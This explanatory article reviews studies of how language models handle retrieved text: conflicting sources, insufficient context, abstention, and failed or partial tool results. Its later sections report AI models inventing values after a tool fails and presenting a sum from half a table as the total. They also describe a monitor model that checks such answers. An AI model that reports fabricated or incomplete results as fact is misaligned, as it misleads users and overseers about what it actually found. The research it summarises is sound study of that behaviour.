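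Models had the most trouble with real disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, handled them suitably in 36.2% of cases, and in 73.3% when it first had to name the type of conflict. Models that failed usually gave only one view, or gave several but strongly favored one. On queries without a conflict, naming the type first lowered Gemini's score from 78.4% to 74.7%. The automatic grader disagreed with people on about one response in nine, so this small drop may be noise, but looking for conflicts may also have led the model to express unwarranted doubt.

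### Which conflicts models resolve

In September 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues introduced a larger collection, ContextConflict, in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. It contains 5,781 examples covering six types of conflict, and they tested seven models on it. Three of the types have a right answer. In misinformation conflicts, genuine evidence appears beside a plausible falsehood. In inferential conflicts, two lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions, such as two diagnoses for one patient. In temporal conflicts, the claims date from different times.

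The other three types call for a balanced summary. In granularity conflicts, the answers differ only in how specific they are, as when one names a syndrome and another names the infection causing it. In perspective conflicts, the results express opposing opinions, and in ambiguity conflicts, they refer to different people or places that share a name.

To score each summary, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each document had influenced it. They used a small separate model to calculate how probable the summary was with different combinations of the documents present. They then measured how unevenly the influence was spread, from 0 (equal shares) to 100 (all from one document). With two documents, the score is the difference between their shares, so a score of 30 means a split of 65% to 35%. The table shows six of the seven models.

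| Model | Inferential (% right) | Misinformation (% right) | Temporal (% right) | Ambiguity (imbalance) | Granularity (imbalance) | Perspective (imbalance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
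| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

Most models did best on temporal conflicts, where they could compare dates, and no model resolved half of the inferential conflicts. The three strongest models were most one-sided when summarizing opposing opinions. Llama 3.1 8B was most one-sided when summarizing people who shared a name, which suggests that it often described one of them and neglected the others. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

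The imbalance score is only a moderately good measure. It matched human judgments about as well as the judges matched each other, which was not very closely (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Equal shares are also a questionable goal when one document is much better than the rest.

The models' internal activity may reflect more conflicts than their answers mention. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, and for most types of conflict the classifiers distinguished conflicting inputs from consistent ones with an AUC above 0.85. This shows that the information is present in the network, but the model may not use it, and the classifiers may have picked up other differences between the two sets of texts.

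Training a model on one kind of conflict can also make it worse at handling another. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conflicts between passages and on conflicts between passages and the model's memory, one after the other. The model scored 79.7 on conflicts between passages when it was trained on those last, but 70.8 when it was trained on them first.

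### Questions chosen for their bad search results

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote 254 questions that return conflicting or unhelpful search results. GPT-4.1 and several other models failed the hardest 111, called Seal-0, on every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Because these questions were selected for failure, low scores on Seal-0 don't show how models perform on ordinary searches, but the set is useful for comparing models when search results are poor.

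Search helped some models on the full set and hurt others. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.8% without search to 63.8% with it, while the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 ran its own searches in ChatGPT, whereas the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most on questions about facts that never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%. It had probably learned many of these facts in training but answered incorrectly because of the search results.

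More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7% on Seal-0 at its low reasoning setting, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high. Pham and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of reasoning gives misleading evidence more chances to cause errors.

Conflicting results are only part of the difficulty. When given only the document with the right answer, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and o3-mini 56.7%. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google also struggled, averaging 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, though the best of them reached 64.0%. On the same sample, o3 scored 28.0%.

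GPT-5 scored 43.2% on Seal-0 in 2025. Kimi K2.5 has since reached 57.4%, the highest of six scores on AnotherWrapper's *Seal 0* leaderboard, dated August 20, 2026. It also ranks first on LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard. Neither leaderboard is a good guide to the best score current models can reach, since all six models are open-weight and come from two Chinese developers. The questions are also public, so a model with web access might find the answers.

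### One false item among twenty

A small amount of bad text can make a model's responses much worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, mixed accurate passages with fake news, false facts, hate speech and private data. When they put one fake news item among twenty accurate passages, the quality of GPT-4o's responses fell by 23%.

They explain this with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a rule from research on animal learning. The rule describes how an animal comes to associate a stimulus, such as a light or a tone, with an outcome, such as food:

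$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \left( \lambda - V_i - \gamma \sum_{j \neq i} V_j \right)$$

Here *V<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of the association with stimulus *i*, and Δ*V<sub>i</sub>* is its change after one more experience. The constant *α<sub>i</sub>* is how noticeable the stimulus is, *β* is how fast the animal learns, and *λ* is the maximum total association for all stimuli together. How much the other stimuli count is set by *γ*, which is normally 1. An animal therefore learns a lot from a stimulus when the outcome is still unexpected, and little when other stimuli already predict it.

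For a language model, Wang and colleagues let *V<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the response draws on text of type *i*. These probabilities add up to 1, and *λ* is also 1, so the formula becomes

$$\Delta V_i = k\,(1 - V_i), \qquad k = \alpha_i \beta (1 - \gamma)$$

The less influence a type of text has so far, the more it gains from one more passage.

Suppose *k* is 0.2 and every passage so far is accurate, so false text has no influence. The first false passage raises that influence to 20%. The second adds 16 points (0.2 × 0.8), bringing it to 36%, the third adds 12.8 points, and the tenth adds only 2.7. If influence were proportional to the number of passages, one false passage among 21 would have less than 5% of the influence.

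Qwen2, a small open model, roughly followed this pattern in a test with a fixed number of passages. Its response quality was 74.1 with no inappropriate passages, 61.9 when one passage in twenty (5%) was inappropriate, and 47.8 when 95% were. The first inappropriate passage accounted for almost half of the total drop.

### Does the rule explain the effect?

The rule fits the general shape of the results, but this is weak evidence that models work this way, because many processes produce a large first effect and smaller later ones. For example, a model that includes one point from each distinct source would include the first false claim and then have little new to add from the next. The 23% is a fall in response quality, not in the share of correct answers. Response quality combines the answer's similarity to a reference answer with the absence of inappropriate content, so a single false sentence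 in an otherwise good answer lowers the score.

The mathematics is also a problem, because when *γ* has its normal value of 1, *k* is zero and extra passages have no effect. (Wang and colleagues print 1 − *γ* as a divisor in the formula, but substituting their own assumptions makes it a multiplier.) The adapted rule works only if *γ* is below 1, and Wang and colleagues note that *γ* changes with the number of passages. Adjusting *γ* for each case makes the curve easier to fit, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the rule.

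The rule describes how an animal's associations change over many experiences, but a language model's parameters stay fixed as it reads. Wang and colleagues call the analogy approximate.

Changing the order of the passages could test this rule. If the rule applies to passages in the order a model reads them, with *k* at 0.2, a false passage after twenty accurate ones has an influence of 20%. If the false passage comes first, each of the twenty accurate passages after it reduces its influence by a fifth, leaving about 1%. Text near the end should therefore matter far more than text at the beginning. Wang and colleagues rotated the passages through all positions to average out such effects, so their results don't show whether this is true.

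### The order of the passages

In ContextConflict, however, Yang and colleagues found that the first document had the most influence on summaries in all seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it accounted for 69.0% of the total influence in ambiguity conflicts, where an equal share would have been roughly 34%. The figures were 38.4% against roughly 19% in granularity conflicts, and 35.0% against roughly 22% in perspective conflicts. The effect persisted when the documents were shuffled, and it was already visible in the model's internal activity before it wrote anything.

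Yang and colleagues also tested whether the imbalance causes errors. They shifted Llama's internal activity towards the average of what each document produced on its own. Its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, although the documents supported somewhat fewer of its claims. This is fairly good evidence that neglecting later documents contributes to the errors, at least in a small model.

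Position seems to matter less when only one document contains the answer. An earlier study found that models overlooked evidence in the middle of a long input. But when Pham and colleagues placed one useful document among 12, 20 or 30 distractors, accuracy did not consistently drop when that document was in the middle. The number of distractors mattered more. When the useful document came first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 distractors to 3.9% with 30.

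These findings are compatible, because finding the one relevant document is a different task from dividing attention between several relevant ones that disagree. Not all models favor the beginning, however. A 2024 study of a collection called ConflictBank found that larger models favored later evidence. But if an assistant does favor the first result, the search engine's ranking determines both which pages the model receives and which of them has the most influence. For the bridge, the answer might depend on whether the page with 1931 or the page with 1934 ranked first.

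### Arguments on contested issues

Retrieved text can also change a model's stated position on questions with no factual answer. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 contested US issues from a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, with human-written arguments for both sides. They asked models to choose a side after seeing no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each. They worded the questions neutrally and shuffled the arguments, so neither the wording nor a fixed order explains the results. Five models answered questions on all the issues, and four more answered questions on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

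When asked whether historic statues should come down, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered yes and no equally often if it had no arguments to read. With only arguments in favor, it always answered yes, and with only arguments against, it answered no 97.2% of the time. With three arguments against and one in favor, it answered no only 59.4% of the time.

Sometimes one opposing argument reversed the result. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, negatively after reading only arguments against it. When one argument in favor was added, it judged the law negatively 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the model's stated position by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

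This looks like the effect of the fake news item, but Llama may already have leaned towards the law, in which case one favorable argument may have been enough for it to return to its usual answer. Triedman and Shmatikov also found many issues on which models barely changed position. On their open-mindedness scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts only changes of side, the five models tested on all issues scored between 5 and 7.

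The test also required models to pick a side, which is the wrong response to a real disagreement under Cattan and colleagues' scheme. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when it had no arguments to read, but it never refused once it had them, even when both sides had the same number of arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov suggest that its developer trained it not to state political views. If so, that training did not carry over to prompts with retrieved text. All nine models are now old, and current products may behave differently.

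### Answers that hide a disagreement

A response can be faithful to one source while leaving out another that contradicts it. Most measures of faithfulness miss this, because they count a claim as supported if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that checks every claim against every document separately. A language model splits the response into claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. If *D*<sup>+</sup> is the number of documents that support a claim and *D*<sup>−</sup> the number that contradict it, the two scores for a response with *m* claims are

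$$\text{Count} = \frac{\text{claims with } D^+ > 0 \text{ and } D^- > 0}{m}, \qquad \text{Ratio} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{\text{claims}} \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

Lower count and ratio scores are better. Suppose a response states that the Tarnholt Bridge opened in 1934 and is made of steel. Two pages give 1934, one gives 1931, and all three mention steel. The count score is 0.5 because the pages disagree about one of the two claims. The ratio score is 0.17, the average of 1/3 for the date, which one of the three pages contradicts, and 0 for the steel. If the response instead says that most pages give 1934 but one gives 1931, both scores can fall to zero because each page supports at least part of that claim.

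Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. About half of the claims in the reports contradicted some of the pages. The count score was 0.51 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3-32B. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts barely helped the two GPT models and raised Qwen3's score to 0.56.

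The scores imply that the models mostly sided with the majority. GPT-5.4 Mini's ratio score was 0.15, so fewer than 30% of the pages that took a side on a typical disputed claim contradicted it.

The figure of half probably overstates hidden disagreement. If a report explains that one page recommends something and another advises against it, the software may split the sentence into two claims, each contradicted by one of the pages. The report then scores badly even though it described the disagreement fairly. This may also explain why the instructions to attribute every view made so little difference. The measure also treats all pages as equally reliable, so an accurate answer scores worse if the results include one crank website.

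### When mixed results help

Conflicting pages can improve an answer if they prompt the model to reconsider. Liu and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with two possible answers to each. Models first answered using ten Google results. The researchers then ran ConflictScore on the response, showed the model any conflicts detected, and asked it to answer again.

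All four models improved. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 84.85% to 88.96%, compared with 86.78% when the prompt only encouraged it to consider the evidence. On the questions where ConflictScore found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini gained only about one percentage point overall.

A conflict between pages is a good reason for a model to recheck its answer, but it doesn't show which page is right. In one successful correction, the model was asked about the biggest university "in the country" and first chose the University of Phoenix. After seeing that some pages named other universities, it switched to the right answer, which was that it depends on the country. In a less successful case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because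 several pages said that chewing it is illegal.

Mixed results also have the advantage of including the right answer. In SealQA, o3 answered 34.7% of questions correctly when the results conflicted and 30.0% when no result contained the answer. The gap is small, and some of it may exist because the questions with conflicting results were easier, since other models also did slightly better on them without search.

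For the bridge, suppose two pages give 1934 and one gives 1931. If the pages are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the 1931 page cancels out one of the 1934 pages, leaving an 80% chance of 1934. If one of the 1934 pages copied the other, the odds are even. A good answer would therefore give 1934 as the more likely year, mention 1931, and express a confidence between 50% and 80%.

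## When the search results do not contain the answer

A search may return ten pages about the Tarnholt Bridge, none of which gives the year it opened. Models often guess in this situation instead of abstaining, especially when the results seem to contain the answer.

### What counts as enough

Sufficient context is retrieved text with enough information to give a definite answer. For a question *Q* and a retrieved text *C*, Joren and colleagues define it as follows:

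$$(Q, C) \text{ is sufficient} \iff \text{there is an } A' \text{ that is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

The definition doesn't depend on the true answer, so three pages that wrongly date the bridge to 1931 count as sufficient context for a false answer. The definition is deliberately written this way because an assistant has no true answer to check against when it decides whether to respond.

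Ambiguity can make a text insufficient. Suppose someone asks which country Ali lives in, and the only relevant sentence is "Ali lives in Paris". That could mean Paris in France or Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France.

This standard is strict. A model that reads that Ali lives in Paris and answers France has answered from insufficient context, but it hasn't been careless, since most people would give the same answer and would usually be right.

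The standard is also all-or-nothing. It puts pages that narrow down the answer, for example by naming a genus or family, in the same class as pages that give no help (*CLADE*, 2026). A text can also cover only part of a question, in which case a model should answer that part and abstain on the rest (*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, 2026).

### Abstention with and without retrieval

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on three sets of questions. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time, while HotpotQA and Musique often require combining several facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, judged whether each context was sufficient. A language model marked each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, here meaning a wrong answer.

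All three leading models abstained less often with retrieved text. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that any retrieved text, useful or not, may make a model more confident and so more willing to answer.

Some of this fall in abstention is desirable, because the rates include questions that the retrieved text does answer. In Musique, 44.6% of the questions came with sufficient context, so a model that answered exactly those would abstain on the other 55.4%. By that standard, Claude's 52% looks reasonable and Gemini's 18.6% is far too low. Gemini's 100% abstention without retrieval probably reflects the prompt more than the model's ability, since it could surely have answered some of the questions.

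An overall rate can't show whether a model abstained on the right questions. When Joren and colleagues looked separately at the questions with insufficient context, they found that all the models answered many of them wrongly instead of abstaining.

Yet the leading models also answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. The researchers think parametric knowledge explains most of this, but it can't explain all of it, because models still got many of these questions right after the researchers removed the ones they could answer without retrieval. Some right answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model combined a fact from the text with one from its parametric knowledge. One question was which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists actresses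 but not their roles in the series, so the role has to come from parametric knowledge.

Partial evidence can therefore make a model more likely both to answer and to be right. Requiring the model to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would prevent those correct answers.

### Selective generation

The remedy that Joren and colleagues propose, *selective generation*, combines two signals to decide whether the user sees an answer. The model estimates the probability *c* that its own answer is correct, and a smaller model judges whether the context is sufficient (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = 0). A logistic regression, fitted on past answers, turns these into one estimate of the chance that the answer is right:

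$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bc + ds)}}$$

The system abstains if *p* is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the fitted values are *a* = −2, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, and the threshold is 60%. If the model is 70% confident that the bridge opened in 1934, *p* is 75% with sufficient context, so the system answers, and 52% without it, so the system abstains. If the model is 95% confident, *p* is 70% even without sufficient context, so the system answers. The method therefore keeps some of the right answers that a blanket rule would lose.

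A higher threshold makes the answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. The researchers therefore compared methods at the same share of questions answered, measuring accuracy on those questions only. Adding the judgement of sufficiency raised this accuracy by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using the model's confidence alone. The largest gain was over 10%, for the small model Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, when the system answered only the questions with the highest confidence. The same model did not improve on Musique, where the judgement of sufficiency had no weight in the regression.

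The gains are modest for a method that adds a second model to every question. But the method works with closed models because it only filters their answers, and developers can set a higher threshold for a medical service than for a trivia game.

### The same problem in newer models

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran the closest test of newer models in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They gave search agents an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, from which they had deleted every passage that contained the answer to the question. The search tool still returned its five best matches, so the agents saw passages on related subjects. The agents could search up to eight times. The test used 257 questions that people had typed into Google and 300 that require two linked facts. The table gives the percentage of questions with each result.

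| Model | Google questions: wrong | Right from memory | Abstained | Two-step questions: wrong | Right from memory | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.6 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.8 | 47.7 | 28.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.9 | 41.6 | 0.4 | 49.7 | 41.3 | 2.0 |

The remaining runs ended without an answer. The two stronger models almost never abstained. When Opus 5.5 answered, it was right about 45% of the time, which is within the range for the 2024 models with insufficient context. Across all the agents in the study, 65% of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage.

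This isn't a true replication, because the researchers don't compare these rates with the models' rates without search. The wrong-answer rates are also upper limits, since the software graded answers by matching strings and could reject a correct answer that was worded differently. The prompt asked for a final answer of a few words, which left the models little room to explain that an answer came from memory.

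Retrieval can also make models abstain more. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, reports a test in which models answered questions with or without five retrieved abstracts. With the abstracts, the abstention rate rose from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. When the search missed the relevant paper, the models treated the information as unavailable instead of trying to answer from memory. Both models scored worse overall with the abstracts than without them.

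*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any passages. It abstained in all 147 runs in which it received true but irrelevant passages. For example, it could answer that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when the retrieved passages lacked this fact, it replied that it didn't have enough information. These abstentions followed the prompt, which restricted answers to the context.

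These results also differ partly because the models abstained at different rates without retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question, so retrieval could only lower its rate. Qwen3.8 almost never abstained, so its rate could mostly only rise. The results therefore don't show that retrieval in general makes models less likely to abstain, or more likely.

A model that abstains readily can also fail to answer when the search results do contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured the rate of such abstentions at 12.0% for the large open model Qwen3-235B, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to abstain this way more often.

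### Documents from the wrong year

A distractor is especially hard to reject when it has the same format as the right document. For example, if the answer is in a company's 2023 annual report, the 2022 report has the same headings and a figure in the same place.

Seekr, an AI company, tested this with US Treasury financial statements from different years. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports the results for two open models on 80 questions.

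| Statements the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct one and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row counts only the questions that the models answered. Most of the drop in that row occurred because the search selected the wrong statement. On many questions, the models presumably gave a figure from another year when they should have said they didn't have the right statement. A user would find such an error hard to spot, because the figure is real and the source is official.

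The smaller drop in the second row occurred when the model had been given the correct statement. The net loss was eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, and a difference of four in 80 could easily be chance. Seekr sells AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that document search needs extra checks. Both models date from 2024. The finding that retrieval caused most of the errors is more convincing than the size of the effect in the second row.

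A similar error appears in *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about company filings. One question concerned fiscal year 2025, but the retrieved text also covered later changes to export controls, and the agent based its answer on those. The system then added a rule to prefer evidence from the period in the question. Checking the date is an easy way to guard against this error when the documents state their period clearly.

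*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that general instructions to abstain worked well for small models when the passages lacked the answer, but not when they contained a false one. The paper compared the models under matched conditions, always with five passages. For the false-answer condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one.

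The second condition is a harsh test, though, because it counts only abstention as correct. A passage with a plausible false answer is sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition, so a model that has never learned the fact has no reason to abstain. The Treasury questions are fairer in this respect, because the year on the statement shows that it is the wrong statement.

### A missing option in a medical exam

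In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) examined missing information in medicine. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they counted as abstention.

GPT-4o abstained in 38.2% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 36.8%, Mistral 7B in 23.8%, GPT-5 in 19.2% and Llama 3 8B in 15.6%. GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, even though it had answered 82.8% of the original questions correctly, the most of any model.

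The low rates may be due more to the wording of the option than to the models. The researchers removed an answer choice but kept all the clinical information. A model that works out the right diagnosis and can't find it in the list would be wrong to say the information is insufficient, so it may pick the closest remaining answer instead. This would also explain why GPT-5 abstained so rarely. An option such as "none of these" would have made the test fairer.

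The study involved no retrieval either. It shows that models often pick a wrong option when every substantive option is wrong, but it provides little evidence about how an assistant would respond to a patient record that lacks a test result.

### One confirmed fact in a chain

Some questions require a model to find several facts in order. To say where the teacher of the Tarnholt Bridge's engineer was born, a model must identify the engineer, then the teacher, then the teacher's country of birth. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, claims that confirming one such fact makes a model more confident in a wrong answer than confirming none. On this account, once the engineer's name is confirmed, the model builds on it and fills in the teacher and the country from memory.

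Lathkar tested Claude Sonnet on 160 three-step questions, giving it retrieved text plus none, one, two or all three of the facts needed for the answer. The score was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. The claim depends on the rise from 0.613 to 0.656.

The score is not a rate of confident errors. Software rated how confident each answer sounded, based on how rarely it hedged and how many names it contained. Lathkar also recorded whether a different system, which searches a graph of linked facts, had scored higher on the same question than ordinary retrieval. If *G* is the set of questions on which the graph system did better, the score is

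$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{an answer in } G \text{ sounds more confident than an answer outside } G)$$

with 0.5 meaning no relationship. A score above 0.5 means that Claude sounded more confident on the questions where the graph system would have helped.

That is a weak proxy for an answer being wrong. Ordinary retrieval scored 0.083 out of 1 on the full set these questions came from, so most answers were probably wrong both inside *G* and outside it. The labels also stayed fixed as the facts were added. If the engineer's name helped Claude find the right country and state it confidently, that could raise the score just as a confident error would. Supplying a name also gives the model a name to repeat, and repeating it is enough to make the answer count as more confident.

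The rise is also small for a sample of 160 questions. If half of them were in *G*, a standard formula gives each score a standard error of about 0.044, which is as large as the rise. The difference may be somewhat more precise than this suggests because both conditions use the same questions. But the reported significance tests compare each score only with 0.5, so they do not show whether the two scores differ significantly from each other.

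Lathkar proposes a general rule that the effect appears once a model has a third of the facts, rounded down to a whole number. But Claude Haiku's score peaked after two facts instead of one, and Llama 3.1 8B's score did not rise after one. Lathkar explains this by saying that the threshold depends on the model's ability, which makes the rule harder to refute. The evidence for the proposed remedy, prompting the model to be humble, is also weak because Lathkar compares GPT-4o with the prompt to Claude without it.

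The experiment shows that confident wording was a poor reason to trust an answer to these questions, but that this pattern largely disappeared when the model had every fact it needed. It doesn't establish that giving the model one fact is worse than giving it none.

A more direct test is to delete a fact and count how often models still answer, as *Less but Sufficient* (2026) does with sets of linked facts. In 41% to 44% of cases, deleting one fact left no way to derive an answer. Seven open models still answered between 17.4% and 50.6% of these questions in one collection, and between 2.0% and 25.9% in another. So models often answer even when a necessary fact is missing, although the rate depends heavily on the model and the questions.

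### Tools that fail without an error message

Sometimes a search or database lookup returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does next. The researchers invented internal systems for banks, airlines, hospitals and other organizations, and asked the model for exact values, such as an account balance. Because these values existed nowhere else, the model could not know them from training and had to call a tool, which always failed.

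The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output didn't support or a false reason for declining, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. Under a typical business prompt, 14.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses were dishonest. The rate varied greatly with the kind of failure.

| What the tool returned | Marked as an error | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Yes | 0.0% |
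| A response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| An empty result | No | 8.1% |
| Data without the requested field | No | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | No | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | No | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | No | 45.3% |

The model reported the error when the tool returned one. When the tool indicated success but returned no usable value, the model had to recognize the failure itself. It did worst when something else appeared in place of the value.

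The 45.3% probably overstates how often users would be misled. A response counted as a fabrication if the model invented a balance of $4,182.30, but also if it repeated the garbled characters as the balance, which a user would notice. Empty results, which a web search can also return, led to dishonest responses much less often.

Adding one instruction reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model had to begin with a line that gave the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Of 688 cases, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a failure label, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do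 when a tool fails.

The instruction also helped when the researchers added it to the prompts of three of those frameworks, though 3.6% to 6.1% of responses were still dishonest. The main uncertainty is how it affects successful searches, because every tool call in the test failed and a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have received a perfect score. Developers would need to check how often the instruction makes a model reject good results.

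### Partial results

A plausible but incomplete result can be more dangerous than an empty one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks that involved real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail in each run. In 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer 45.6% of the time, often by finding another route, and reported the failure or gave no answer 37.1% of the time. In the other 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate of such answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 19.0%.

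In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent used the genuine numbers from those rows and added them correctly, but it reported the result, $32,000, as total revenue "across all rows". The true total was $48,750.

The researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. This is good causal evidence that misleading content makes fabrication more likely. It is also much stronger support for the idea that partial evidence encourages false answers than the small rise Lathkar found.

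Cut-off responses caused few problems in the table above because, in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the response broke off before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. Half a sales table, however, is enough to calculate a believable total. Similarly, in web search, a snippet might end before giving the year a bridge opened, which leaves the model no year to report. But if the snippet lists 10 of the bridge's 20 repairs and someone asks for the total cost, the model could add up those 10 and present the sum as the total.

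The agents usually didn't detect the problem. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Telling them to report unavailable data and never invent values cut the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't follow the instruction if it doesn't detect that data is missing. Written reasoning helped more. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

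They also added a second, stronger model to monitor the agents, and software that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' output. This reduced fabrication to 10.8% and raised correct answers to 56.3%. With partial data, however, the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor intervened only after an error message, which partial data doesn't produce. The software could also accept a total calculated from half a table, because the total matched the rows the agent received.

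### A search tool that can refuse

If models do better when told that a search has failed, the search tool could report the failure. Ordinary tools return their best matches even when none is relevant. In their tests with deleted answers, Chandradevan and colleagues had the tool replace passages with a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. A second version also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". The researchers compared both versions with an ordinary tool and with a system prompt that told the model to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence. The table shows how often the models abstained on the Google questions.

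| Model | Ordinary search | Refusal explained | Refusal with suggestion | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 33.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 69.6% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 21.4% |

For Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5, the refusal worked much better than the system prompt. The suggestion reduced Haiku's wrong answers from 50.6% to 16.7%, while its correct answers from memory fell only from 14.8% to 9.3%. Returning an empty list helped less, raising Haiku's abstention rate to 25.3%. Returning the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant made almost no difference.

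Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the refusals and answered from memory. This is defensible for a model that has memorized many of the answers, as long as it labels them as coming from memory. After an explained refusal, Opus answered 46.3% of the Google questions correctly and the same share incorrectly.

The system prompt made Opus abstain more, but mostly on questions it would have answered correctly. On the Google questions, its share of correct answers fell by 19.4 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by only 2.3. On the two-step questions, correct answers fell by 12.3 points and wrong answers by 5.7. A higher abstention rate can therefore leave users worse off.

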